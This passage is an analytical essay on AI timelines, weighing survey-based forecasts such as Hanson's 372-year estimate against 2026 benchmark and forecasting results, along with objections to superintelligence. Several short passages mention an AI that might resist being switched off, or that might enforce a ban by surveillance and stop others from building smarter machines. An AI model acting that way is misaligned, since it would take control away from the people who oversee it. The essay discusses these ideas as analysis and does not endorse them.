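The answers vary enormously, partly because the fields differ, but researchers in the same field also disagreed. For language, Cardie's answer implies another 80 years to reach the human level, and Kautz's implies 180. They disagreed more about constraint satisfaction, which means finding a solution that meets a set of conditions, such as a timetable without clashes. Kautz and another specialist said that computers had already reached or passed the human level 20 years earlier. Francesca Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said her field had come 10 percent of the way and was slowing down.

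They were probably measuring different things. Computers have long been better than people at making a timetable once someone has written down the conditions it must meet, but identifying those conditions takes other skills. Hanson gives a similar example in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He suggests that AI researchers might say they can already reproduce the core abilities of insects. But he thinks an insect's intelligence lies mostly in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings, and by that standard the same AI has much further to go.

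Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, so that hindsight wouldn't favor areas that happened to do well. But this leaves out methods that nobody had in mind then, and those could make the remaining progress much faster.

### Where the figure of 372 years comes from

*Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by the research group AI Impacts, converts the answers of Hanson's 15 or so respondents into a median of 372 years from 2020 until human-level AI. The calculation assumes that progress stays at its average rate and that AI reaches human level when the median field does.

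A median answer of 5 percent in 2012 produces this figure of 372 years, which is 400 years in total, minus the 20 already spent and the eight between 2012 and 2020. A median of 10 percent would have given 172 years. The estimate therefore shifts by two centuries depending on which of two round numbers was the median, and in this survey one researcher's impression could decide that.

AI Impacts made the same calculation with 107 answers from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and got 36 years, about a tenth of Hanson's 372. Hanson suggested that experience explained the difference, since he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. The data partly support him. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, while answers from those with 20 years or more implied 142. But the second group had only eight people, and 142 is still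 far below 372.

Veterans and newcomers can report different rates of progress without disagreeing about the history. Suppose a field covers 0.1 percent of the distance to its goal each year for 15 years, then 1 percent a year for five. A veteran of all 20 years has seen 6.5 percent covered, and at that average rate the remaining 93.5 percent would take about 288 years. A newcomer who saw only the last five years has seen 1 percent covered each year, and at that rate the rest would take about 94 years.

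The newcomer's figure is better than the veteran's if the faster pace lasts, but worse if it was only a temporary boom. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of researchers said progress in their field was accelerating. In Hanson's survey, four of the nine who answered that question said the same.

The assumption of a constant rate also implies a great deal of growth in computing capacity. If capacity doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years, so Hanson's respondents had the help of that increase in covering their 5 percent. If the next 372 years were like the last 20, capacity would double another 186 times and end up 10⁵⁶ times larger, which no technology could supply. Therefore, either computing power stops growing, or researchers reach the human level with far less of it than the extrapolation implies.

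Suppose human-level AI requires a millionfold increase in computing power, which takes 40 years at that rate. After 20 years, researchers have a thousandth of the power they need. If they report that they have come 0.1 percent of the way, Hanson's method gives a total of 20,000 years instead of the actual 40.

This objection is weaker if the main obstacle is a missing idea, because more chips don't guarantee that anyone will have it. But in that case, there is no reason to think the delay is proportional to the distance left.

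### The same fields in 2026

If Hanson's guess for his own field had been right, and the rate had stayed the same, research on probability would be 9 to 17 percent of the way to human abilities in 2026. The closest available test is forecasting real events, which requires estimating probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on the same questions. The AI team was behind by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points by spring 2026, and 0.26 points by summer. The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant.

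The professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further, saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. He lists other kinds of forecast as open challenges, such as how one event would change the chance of another, but even so, 17 percent is much too low.

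At a constant pace, Cardie's answer implied that computers would reach the human level in language in 2093. Shanahan's implied 2192 for knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts and meanings in a form that computers can reason with. Researchers once expected to program the connection between words and meanings by hand. Fortune (2026), in an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, describes how language models instead developed their own way of representing meaning by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Shanahan may have been right that 90 percent of the work remained under the old method, but developers found a different one.

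Mitchell's answer implied 380 more years for analogical reasoning. The nearest benchmark is perhaps ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), AI scores on it rose from under 10 percent to over 90 percent in less than two years. This is weaker evidence than the forecasting results, because people also use analogies in science, law and conversation, where there may be no fixed set of examples or single right answer.

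Robotic grasping has also improved, but even GEN-1 is reliable only at certain tasks, so the field remains much further from the human level. Dollar's answer in 2014 was among the lowest Hanson received, and Cardie's was among the highest. So the researchers seem to have had some idea of which problems were harder, and the order of their estimates has proved more accurate than the dates.

### The large surveys

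*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from the fall of 2023. The researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that science continued without major disruption. This is a higher standard than human-level AI as most people understand it, since it includes physical work. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

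Grace and colleagues asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2116, almost 70 years later than the answer for tasks, although an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. They don't know why the two answers differ so much. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers asked to name the year when machines would have a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task gave answers that averaged 17 years away. Those asked for the probability by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

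A forecast that doubles when the question is reworded can't be precise, but the whole range, from 17 to 93 years, is much shorter than 372 years. Selection might explain part of the difference, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

Mathematics gives the clearest check on these forecasts. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupations machines would take over last, researchers most often named the "Computer and Mathematical" category.

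The next round of estimates was no more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its models' solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

A more careful survey did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts since June 2025, and they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A quarter of them gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 percent. Todd, who also joined the panel, gave a 7 percent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

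### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

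| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

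Todd had expected faster progress than most panelists on both tests. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new. He also read test scores as a direct measure of how far models were from the top. On the kind of curve these scores tend to follow, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so a model with a low score can be much closer to the top than it looks. Hanson's survey has the same weakness. If a field is 5 percent of the way and that share doubles every five years, it needs about 22 more years, not 380.

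Todd's scoring is limited because he chose which forecasts to include, the period is short, and most of his measures have a clear numerical answer. AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, so he may have overstated how badly people misjudged AI as a whole. Forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now.

*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts from AI Futures Project's 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. Those forecasters already expected human-level AI early, with a median forecast of 2030.

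Other forecasters have overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which the site had graded by September. Of those five, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it will tend to find exaggerated ones.

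*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, is a fairer test of the fast forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the people behind the scenario, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75 percent, and Todd estimates 70 to 90 percent. A forecast that is too fast by a third is wrong by years, whereas Hanson's respondents appear to have been wrong by a century or more in several fields.

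### From 2027 to 2150

Hanson still expects a long wait for human-level AI. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gives a median date of about 2150. He is "pretty sure" it won't come within 30 years, and offers to bet on it. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about impressive AI demonstrations, concluded that machines must be close to outthinking humans, and left school to work on AI. He now says such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how much is left to do.

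Hanson prefers to measure AI by what the economy pays for. He says human workers get by far the largest share of the money, and AI gets only a small fraction of what computers get. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is less than a thousandth of world output, but only about nine more doublings would bring it to half. Those doublings would take until the mid-2030s at one a year, or until well into the next century at one every ten years. Hanson's measure therefore supports a distant date only if AI's share grows slowly, as he says it always has.

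Opinion among people who work closely with AI has moved toward shorter timelines. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy expected AI agents to take another decade to really work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that two months later, after trying some new coding agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than the top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports warnings from experts that superintelligence could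 come as soon as next year.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration for November was below 4 percent even in their fastest model.

If the estimate is right, it is important evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. But METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3, and Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors. They also extrapolate a very recent acceleration well beyond the period in which anyone has observed it. Their forecast changed this much in three months, so it could change again. None of these reasons to doubt a date of 2027 supports a date of 2150.

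### From human level to superintelligence

The estimates that run to centuries all concern when AI will reach the human level, not how long it will then take to reach superintelligence.

| Estimate | When AI reaches the human level | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Within centuries | Above the best humans within decades, and superintelligence within decades of that |
| Hanson | About 2150 | The economy could double every few months |
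| Grace and colleagues | 2047 for all tasks, 2116 for all occupations | "Vastly better" AI has a 10% chance within 2 years and a 60% chance within 30 |

Hanson expects a long wait and then extremely fast economic growth. He says a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. The economy can't double that quickly today because factories can't make workers, and people take decades to raise. That limit disappears once factories can make human-level AI. If the economy doubled every three months, it would grow as much in five years as it would in 300 years at today's rate. An economy could grow that fast without superintelligent systems. But it would also pay for enormous numbers of AI researchers, and the growth models suggest that progress can continue with that many researchers even when ideas become harder to find.

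The researchers in the large surveys were less sure. Grace and colleagues asked them to suppose that machines could already do every task better than people, and to estimate the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession 30 years later. The median answer among about 280 respondents was 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent chance that it would take longer or never happen. This is the strongest support that the surveys offer for a slow arrival of superintelligence. These estimates were also much more stable than the researchers' forecast dates. The median rose from 50 percent in 2016 to 60 percent in 2022, and stayed there in 2023, when the forecast for human-level performance moved 13 years closer.

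Respondents to the same survey gave an 80 percent chance of a dramatic acceleration in the world's technological progress within 30 years of human-level machines, but only 20 percent within two years. They also read a short argument for an intelligence explosion, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly right. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on more recent interviews with 25 leading researchers, found that they remain divided about whether AI can keep improving itself.

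Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a shorter estimate for a similar step. Alexander, who writes the blog, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. He gives a 50 percent chance that this takes less than four years and a 75 percent chance that it takes less than ten. His main reason is that in many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller.

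That argument depends on a measure of distance as much as Hanson's survey did. The gap between an expert and a genius may look small on a test but take more work to cross than everything before it, especially as AI runs out of human examples to learn from near the top. But AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best Go players without such examples, so the human level is not a natural stopping point when AI can practice against a clear standard.

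Forecasting may soon provide a less artificial case. AI closed nearly all of a 20-point gap with the professionals in about a year, and its further gain of one point by summer 2026 is too small to distinguish from chance. If AI soon moves well ahead, that will support Alexander's view that it passes quickly through the human range. A tie lasting years would be harder to interpret, because some events are so unpredictable that no forecaster, however intelligent, could do much better.

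Fast progress up to the human level is some evidence of fast progress beyond it, particularly if AI does more and more of the research. But an early date for human-level AI doesn't determine how fast AI improves afterward. In the earlier table of growth rates, capability that grew quadratically from an initial rate of 50 percent a year took 122 years to increase a thousandfold. If AI reached the human level in 2030 and then improved along that curve, it would reach a thousand times that level in 2152.

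## Objections that would rule out slow arrival too

Machines can follow a curve to a thousand times the human level in 2152 only if such a level exists, machines are capable of reaching it, and research continues until they do. If any of these conditions is not met, allowing more centuries won't produce that result. Some critics think intelligence may have a limit not far above us. Others think computers can't match human minds, or that there is no such thing as general intelligence. A catastrophe or a lasting ban could also end the research first.

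### How far above us the limit is

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter explains how intelligence could have an upper limit. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He scores a system by averaging its expected performance over all the environments it might face, giving more weight to simpler ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the highest is that of AIXI, a mathematically ideal agent that no real computer can run.

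A perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it means following every line of play to the end of the game. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter for a machine that could do this for chess, but probably not for Go. Chess programs can therefore keep improving for a very long time without reaching the limit.

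A scale of intelligence that ends at 1 seems to leave little room for superintelligence. If humans score 0.5, nothing can score more than twice as much. But a system that scores 0.995 falls short of perfection by only 0.005, a hundredth of the human shortfall. Hutter shows that the formula 1/(1 − I), where I is intelligence, turns the bounded scale into an unbounded one, on which humans would score 2 and the system 200. He doubts that a change of scale can turn such progress into a real explosion, but adds that a tiny advantage might be decisive when systems compete. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much better than people a system near the limit would be at real work.

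Hutter doubts that humans are close to the limit of intelligence but says he can't rule it out. Kevin Kelly, the critic of "thinkism", takes the possibility more seriously. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he argues that every physical quantity we know of is finite, so intelligence probably is too, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

Humans weren't near the limit of possible skill in chess and Go, even though talented people had studied both games for centuries. Games are a narrow sample of intellectual work, but they show that long human effort doesn't mean the limit is near.

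The known physical limits on computation are also far above the brain's estimated performance. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a device that used 20 watts, as the brain does, could erase up to about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, the device could perform 700 to 7,000 times as many operations as the brain, and a machine can use far more than 20 watts. More computation doesn't always bring more intelligence, just as it can't improve on perfect play in tic-tac-toe, but a shortage of computation is unlikely to stop machines near the human level.

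The world's unpredictability may also limit what a superintelligence could do. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Halving the initial error adds only two days of useful forecasting, and adding 20 days would require measurements about 1,000 times as accurate. A superintelligence would face the same problem. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that such limits are real but points out that people may not be close to them. He cites research in which stock brokers, court judges and clinical psychologists perform badly even with experience, which he attributes to poor feedback. An AI that recorded the outcome of every decision might do much better. But some of these outcomes may be close to random, and even a superintelligence would predict those poorly.

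Another objection is that minds far better than ours are possible, but people aren't clever enough to build the first one. Chalmers calls this a failure of takeoff and finds it implausible, because people already seem able to create systems that program better than they do. AlphaGo Zero's designers didn't have to be better at Go than the program. To rule out superintelligence, a critic would have to show that ability has a low ceiling in most intellectual work, and neither Hutter nor Kelly gives evidence of one.

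### Bringsjord's argument from classes of computation

Selmer Bringsjord, in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, argues that researchers can no longer settle for the general claim that intelligence is information processing. There are different classes of processing. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model that can compute anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory. But it can't solve some problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether that program will eventually stop. "Hypercomputation" means hypothetical processes that could solve such problems.

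In his commentary on Chalmers, Bringsjord used this distinction to argue that superintelligence is out of reach:

1. AI is a Turing-level system.
2. A Turing-level system can never create a system above the Turing level.
3. Superintelligence would have to be above the Turing level.
4. Therefore AI can never lead to superintelligence.

He also argued that people are already above the Turing level, in which case AI couldn't even match them.

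The third step is the weakest. Chalmers replies that if human minds are Turing-level systems, then so are the minds of mice and apes. The range from a mouse to Einstein fits inside one class of computation, and nothing suggests that Einstein is at the top of it. The second step is also open to question. It holds for what a machine can compute by itself from digital inputs, but an AI that could do experiments and control equipment might build a device that used non-computable processes in nature, if any exist.

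Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought involves non-computable processes, which no algorithm can reproduce. Some philosophers have argued that it does, using Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, but he thinks these arguments fail. And if people did rely on a non-computable process, engineers might be able to use it too. For example, the physicist Roger Penrose believes that thought depends on non-computable quantum processes, but even if he is right, an artificial system could include them.

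Bringsjord's argument therefore fails whether or not human minds are computable, unless they depend on something engineers can never reproduce, such as a nonphysical soul that acts on the brain. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence that they do, but he doesn't consider the question completely settled.

*Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport 2022) treats computability as a mathematical matter, so anyone who says that thought is not computable needs a proof. No such proof has won general acceptance. AlphaGo Zero ran on ordinary computers, so a machine can surpass every human at a difficult intellectual task without hypercomputation.

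In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith make the related argument that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only that it is practically impossible with current mathematics. If he is right, their argument is about the rate of progress, since mathematics can improve. Their argument also assumes that AI has to copy the brain, which language models don't do.

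### Whether anyone can rank intelligence

Kelly's main objection is that intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. He thinks nobody could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, so he considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind that are better than ours in some ways and worse in others.

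Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but superintelligence doesn't require one. Suppose researchers compare two systems on 100 kinds of intellectual work. If one is better at 60 and the other at 40, there may be no answer to which is more intelligent. But if one is far better at 98, it is superior across nearly all of the work, however anyone weighs the scores.

Kelly says that no single AI will do everything better than we do, because engineers always face trade-offs. He compares this to physical ability, where machines as a class can outdo any person, but no single machine can do so in every way. But a group of specialized systems can count as a superintelligence, as in Drexler's proposal, and Kelly's analogy makes such a group seem more likely. Trade-offs also apply mainly when resources are fixed. A modern phone can play better chess than Deep Blue, the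 specialized machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and can also do thousands of other things.

Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion without using the word "intelligence". It requires an ability, G, that helps a system create successors with more G, and another, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming and H scientific reasoning. If G grew 10 percent per generation and a hundredfold gain in H required a thousandfold gain in G, the gain in H would take 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold gain in G.

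This version doesn't need a single scale, but it does need a link between the two abilities. A system that gets better at programming might not get better at judging politics, for example. Chalmers calls the strength of such links an open question. He adds that a better designer doesn't need good political judgment if it can build another system that has it.

The lack of a scale for intelligence is a bigger problem for claims about speed. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophical critique, argues that if we can't rank minds, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially. A defender of slow arrival can accept this, because the claim that machines will eventually outdo people at nearly everything doesn't depend on any particular growth curve.

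### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet goes further than Kelly and says that general intelligence doesn't exist. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems.

Three coin tosses, for example, can come out in eight ways. Two of the eight begin with two heads, and one of those ends in heads and the other in tails. Every other pair of first tosses is also followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no rule for predicting the third toss from the first two can be right more than half the time.

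But the theorem gives worlds without patterns the same weight as worlds like ours. In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky points out that if every sequence of coin flips were equally likely, even 1,000 heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads from past flips, would put the chance of another head at 99.9 percent. The rule does much better than guessing in a world where some coins are biased.

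Yudkowsky also shows that one method can be more general than another. The fixed 73 percent predictor works for one kind of coin, Laplace's rule works for any bias, and a person can also notice when heads and tails alternate. Each method works in more of the worlds we might plausibly live in than the one before, though none works in every conceivable world. People can walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because the same physics applies there. He asks why Chollet's argument doesn't also imply that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees.

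Yann LeCun revived the dispute in December 2025 by calling human generality an illusion, arguing that people are general only with respect to problems they can imagine (Fast Company, *Is the Quest for Artificial General Intelligence Misguided?*, 2025). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*). Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent but considered brains extremely general.

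LeCun's point is a poor argument against superintelligence. If people are specialists who can't imagine many problems, machines have more room to surpass them. LeCun himself doesn't use the point to argue against superintelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* describes a paper he co-wrote that rejects the usual definitions of general intelligence and proposes a different goal that is still superhuman.

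### How progress could stop for good

Even if superintelligence is possible, people might never build it. Chalmers calls the things that could prevent it "defeaters" and divides them into two groups. Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages of resources, while motivational defeaters are a lack of interest or active prevention. He thinks motivational defeaters are more likely. Hutter agrees but doesn't think even those are very likely.

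Only a permanent stop to AI progress rules out slow arrival. A nuclear war that set technology back by a century would delay superintelligence by roughly a century. Human extinction would end AI development unless machines survived to continue it. AI itself could cause either kind of disaster.

A shortage of resources could stop progress more gradually. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature die out when a resource such as energy runs short, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of AI. But in the earlier example, growing 2 percent a year for centuries to reach a thousandfold gain required a research workforce a million times larger. If the money for that workforce ran out, capability might level off below superintelligence.

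To prevent superintelligence, a ban would have to hold for as long as anyone could still build it. Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Even if governments did agree on a worldwide ban, a long timetable would give it many chances to fail. A ban with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century but only a 5 percent chance of lasting three.

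A machine might enforce a ban for longer than governments could. Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to a journal issue on Chalmers's paper describes AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that people could design to delay an intelligence explosion or prevent one forever. Chalmers objects that an AI Nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so a more capable ordinary system would probably exist by the time the Nanny was ready. Enormous international coordination might solve that problem, but one secret project could still build a more capable system first.

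Interest in AI could also fade if research became expensive and brought few benefits. That would be easier to reverse than a ban, since a later generation could start again. Chalmers also suggests that machines somewhat smarter than people might choose not to create successors, because people designed them that way or because they decided it wasn't in their interest. If they also stopped everyone else from creating smarter machines, AI would remain above the human level but below superintelligence.

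### What a longer timetable costs

If the chance of a permanent stop is h each year, the chance that research is still going after t years is:

> S = (1 − h)^t

| Yearly chance of a permanent stop | Still going after 10 years | After 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |

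Defenders of slow arrival can answer most objections about speed by allowing more time, but every extra century makes it more likely that something will permanently stop the research. If the risk of a permanent stop is 0.5 percent a year, a superintelligence that would otherwise be certain to arrive after 100 years of research has a 61 percent chance of arriving. If it needs 300 years, the chance falls to 22 percent.

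The yearly risk of 0.5 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it. Uncertainty about the risk also raises the chance of lasting a long time. If the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 percent, the average is 0.5 percent, but the chance of reaching year 300 is 40 percent instead of 22. Most of that 40 percent comes from the possibility that the risk is low.

The risk could also change over time. If it starts at 0.5 percent a year and halves at the end of each century, the chance that research never stops is about 37 percent. Rapid progress isn't necessarily safer. If a ten-year race to superintelligence carried a 5 percent risk each year, the chance of getting through it would be 60 percent, about the same as for a century at 0.5 percent a year.

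### Whether the claim is too weak to test

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticized Chalmers's argument after hearing him present it. Writing for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, he complained that Chalmers refused to define his levels of AI and that each premise held only if nothing interfered.

Chalmers's paper answers part of this objection. It loosely defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond people's as people's is beyond that of mice. Chalmers also limits defeaters to things that stop people or machines from using an ability they already have, because counting anything that would prevent superintelligence would make his conclusion almost trivial. If AI research remained legal, peaceful and well funded until 2400 and no machine had surpassed the best people by then, no defeater would explain the failure, and Chalmers would be wrong.

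Shortages of resources are harder to classify. If superintelligence needed a billion times the world's energy supply, it is unclear whether people would have the ability to build it but lack the energy, or would lack the ability itself. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry and says it doesn't matter much for his purposes. But it matters for testing the claim, because a defender could blame any failure on a lack of resources. Defenders could prevent this by naming a budget in advance, such as 1 percent of world output each year.

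The forecast date also has to stay fixed. *In the Year 9595* (Shermer, 2012) jokes that the singularity is ten years away and always will be. A forecast of superintelligence "within centuries" has the same fault if each generation restarts the count.

Even if a prediction of superintelligence has a deadline, evidence against it would build up slowly. Suppose someone gives superintelligence an 80 percent chance of arriving in the next 300 years, with every year equally likely, and a 20 percent chance of never arriving. If a century passes without it, their confidence that it will arrive by the deadline should fall only to 73 percent, and after two centuries to 57 percent. The prediction is testable, but nobody now alive is likely to see it decisively fail.

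### Whether the claim is too weak to matter

Winfield compares the gap between narrow AI and human-level AI to the gap between present spaceflight and practical faster-than-light travel. If the comparison holds, human-level AI could be possible in principle and still not deserve much attention. He suggests the gap in AI may be even wider, because physicists have several ideas for faster-than-light drives that are consistent with general relativity, while nobody has a theory of general intelligence.

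The comparison overlooks that human brains show human-level intelligence is physically possible, while no one has ever seen anything travel faster than light. Engineers can also build things before they have a theory of them, as they did with steam engines. The fastest spacecraft has reached less than a thousandth of the speed of light, while AI has already surpassed people at many tasks. Winfield was writing about systems that were very good at one thing, but a single language model can now do many different kinds of work. His comparison fits superintelligence somewhat better, since nobody has an example of it.

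Winfield also argues that superintelligence becomes dangerous only if five things happen: people build human-level AI, it comes to understand fully how it works, it improves itself to superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to switch it off. If each step had a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent. But slow arrival doesn't require all five. Human researchers could improve AI even if no AI fully understood itself, and superintelligence could arrive without doing any harm.

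Winfield worries that speculation about superintelligence distracts people from problems such as climate change. Two commentators on Chalmers's paper made a similar complaint. Chalmers replied that if there is even a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment. He admitted that thinking about an intelligence explosion might not help, but said nobody can judge that without doing a good deal of it first.

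This is a convincing case for a small effort. A hundred researchers at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, which is very little compared with what is at stake. But Chalmers's figure is for an explosion within a century. If superintelligence were certain to be 300 years away, people in 2200 would know far more about it and could do most of the work then. The 1 percent estimate also needs evidence. If the chance were one in a billion, as it may be for faster-than-light travel, the same reasoning would not justify a hundred full-time researchers.

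### What would count against slow arrival

Several things that people could observe well before 2300 would make slow arrival less likely:

- AI stalls below the human level in many fields for decades, even though computing power, data and research spending keep growing. It would be an especially bad sign if each new generation brought half the gain of the one before.
- AI matches the best people in field after field and then stops improving, in work where better results are clearly possible. A tie at tic-tac-toe would tell us nothing, because nobody can do better.
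- Detailed brain emulations repeatedly fail to behave like the original animals, and researchers trace the failures to a process that they can't reproduce by any means.
- Gains in some abilities always bring losses in others, however much computing power developers add, and groups of specialized systems can't make up for the losses.
- A worldwide ban survives changes of government, wars and economic crises, and each decade it becomes harder to evade.

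A single missed forecast would be much weaker evidence against slow arrival. AI researchers have often made optimistic predictions, been disappointed and later made progress with a different method, so even a ten-year stall would not rule it out. Superintelligence in 2027 would also prove the slow timetable wrong, because it would have arrived too early.
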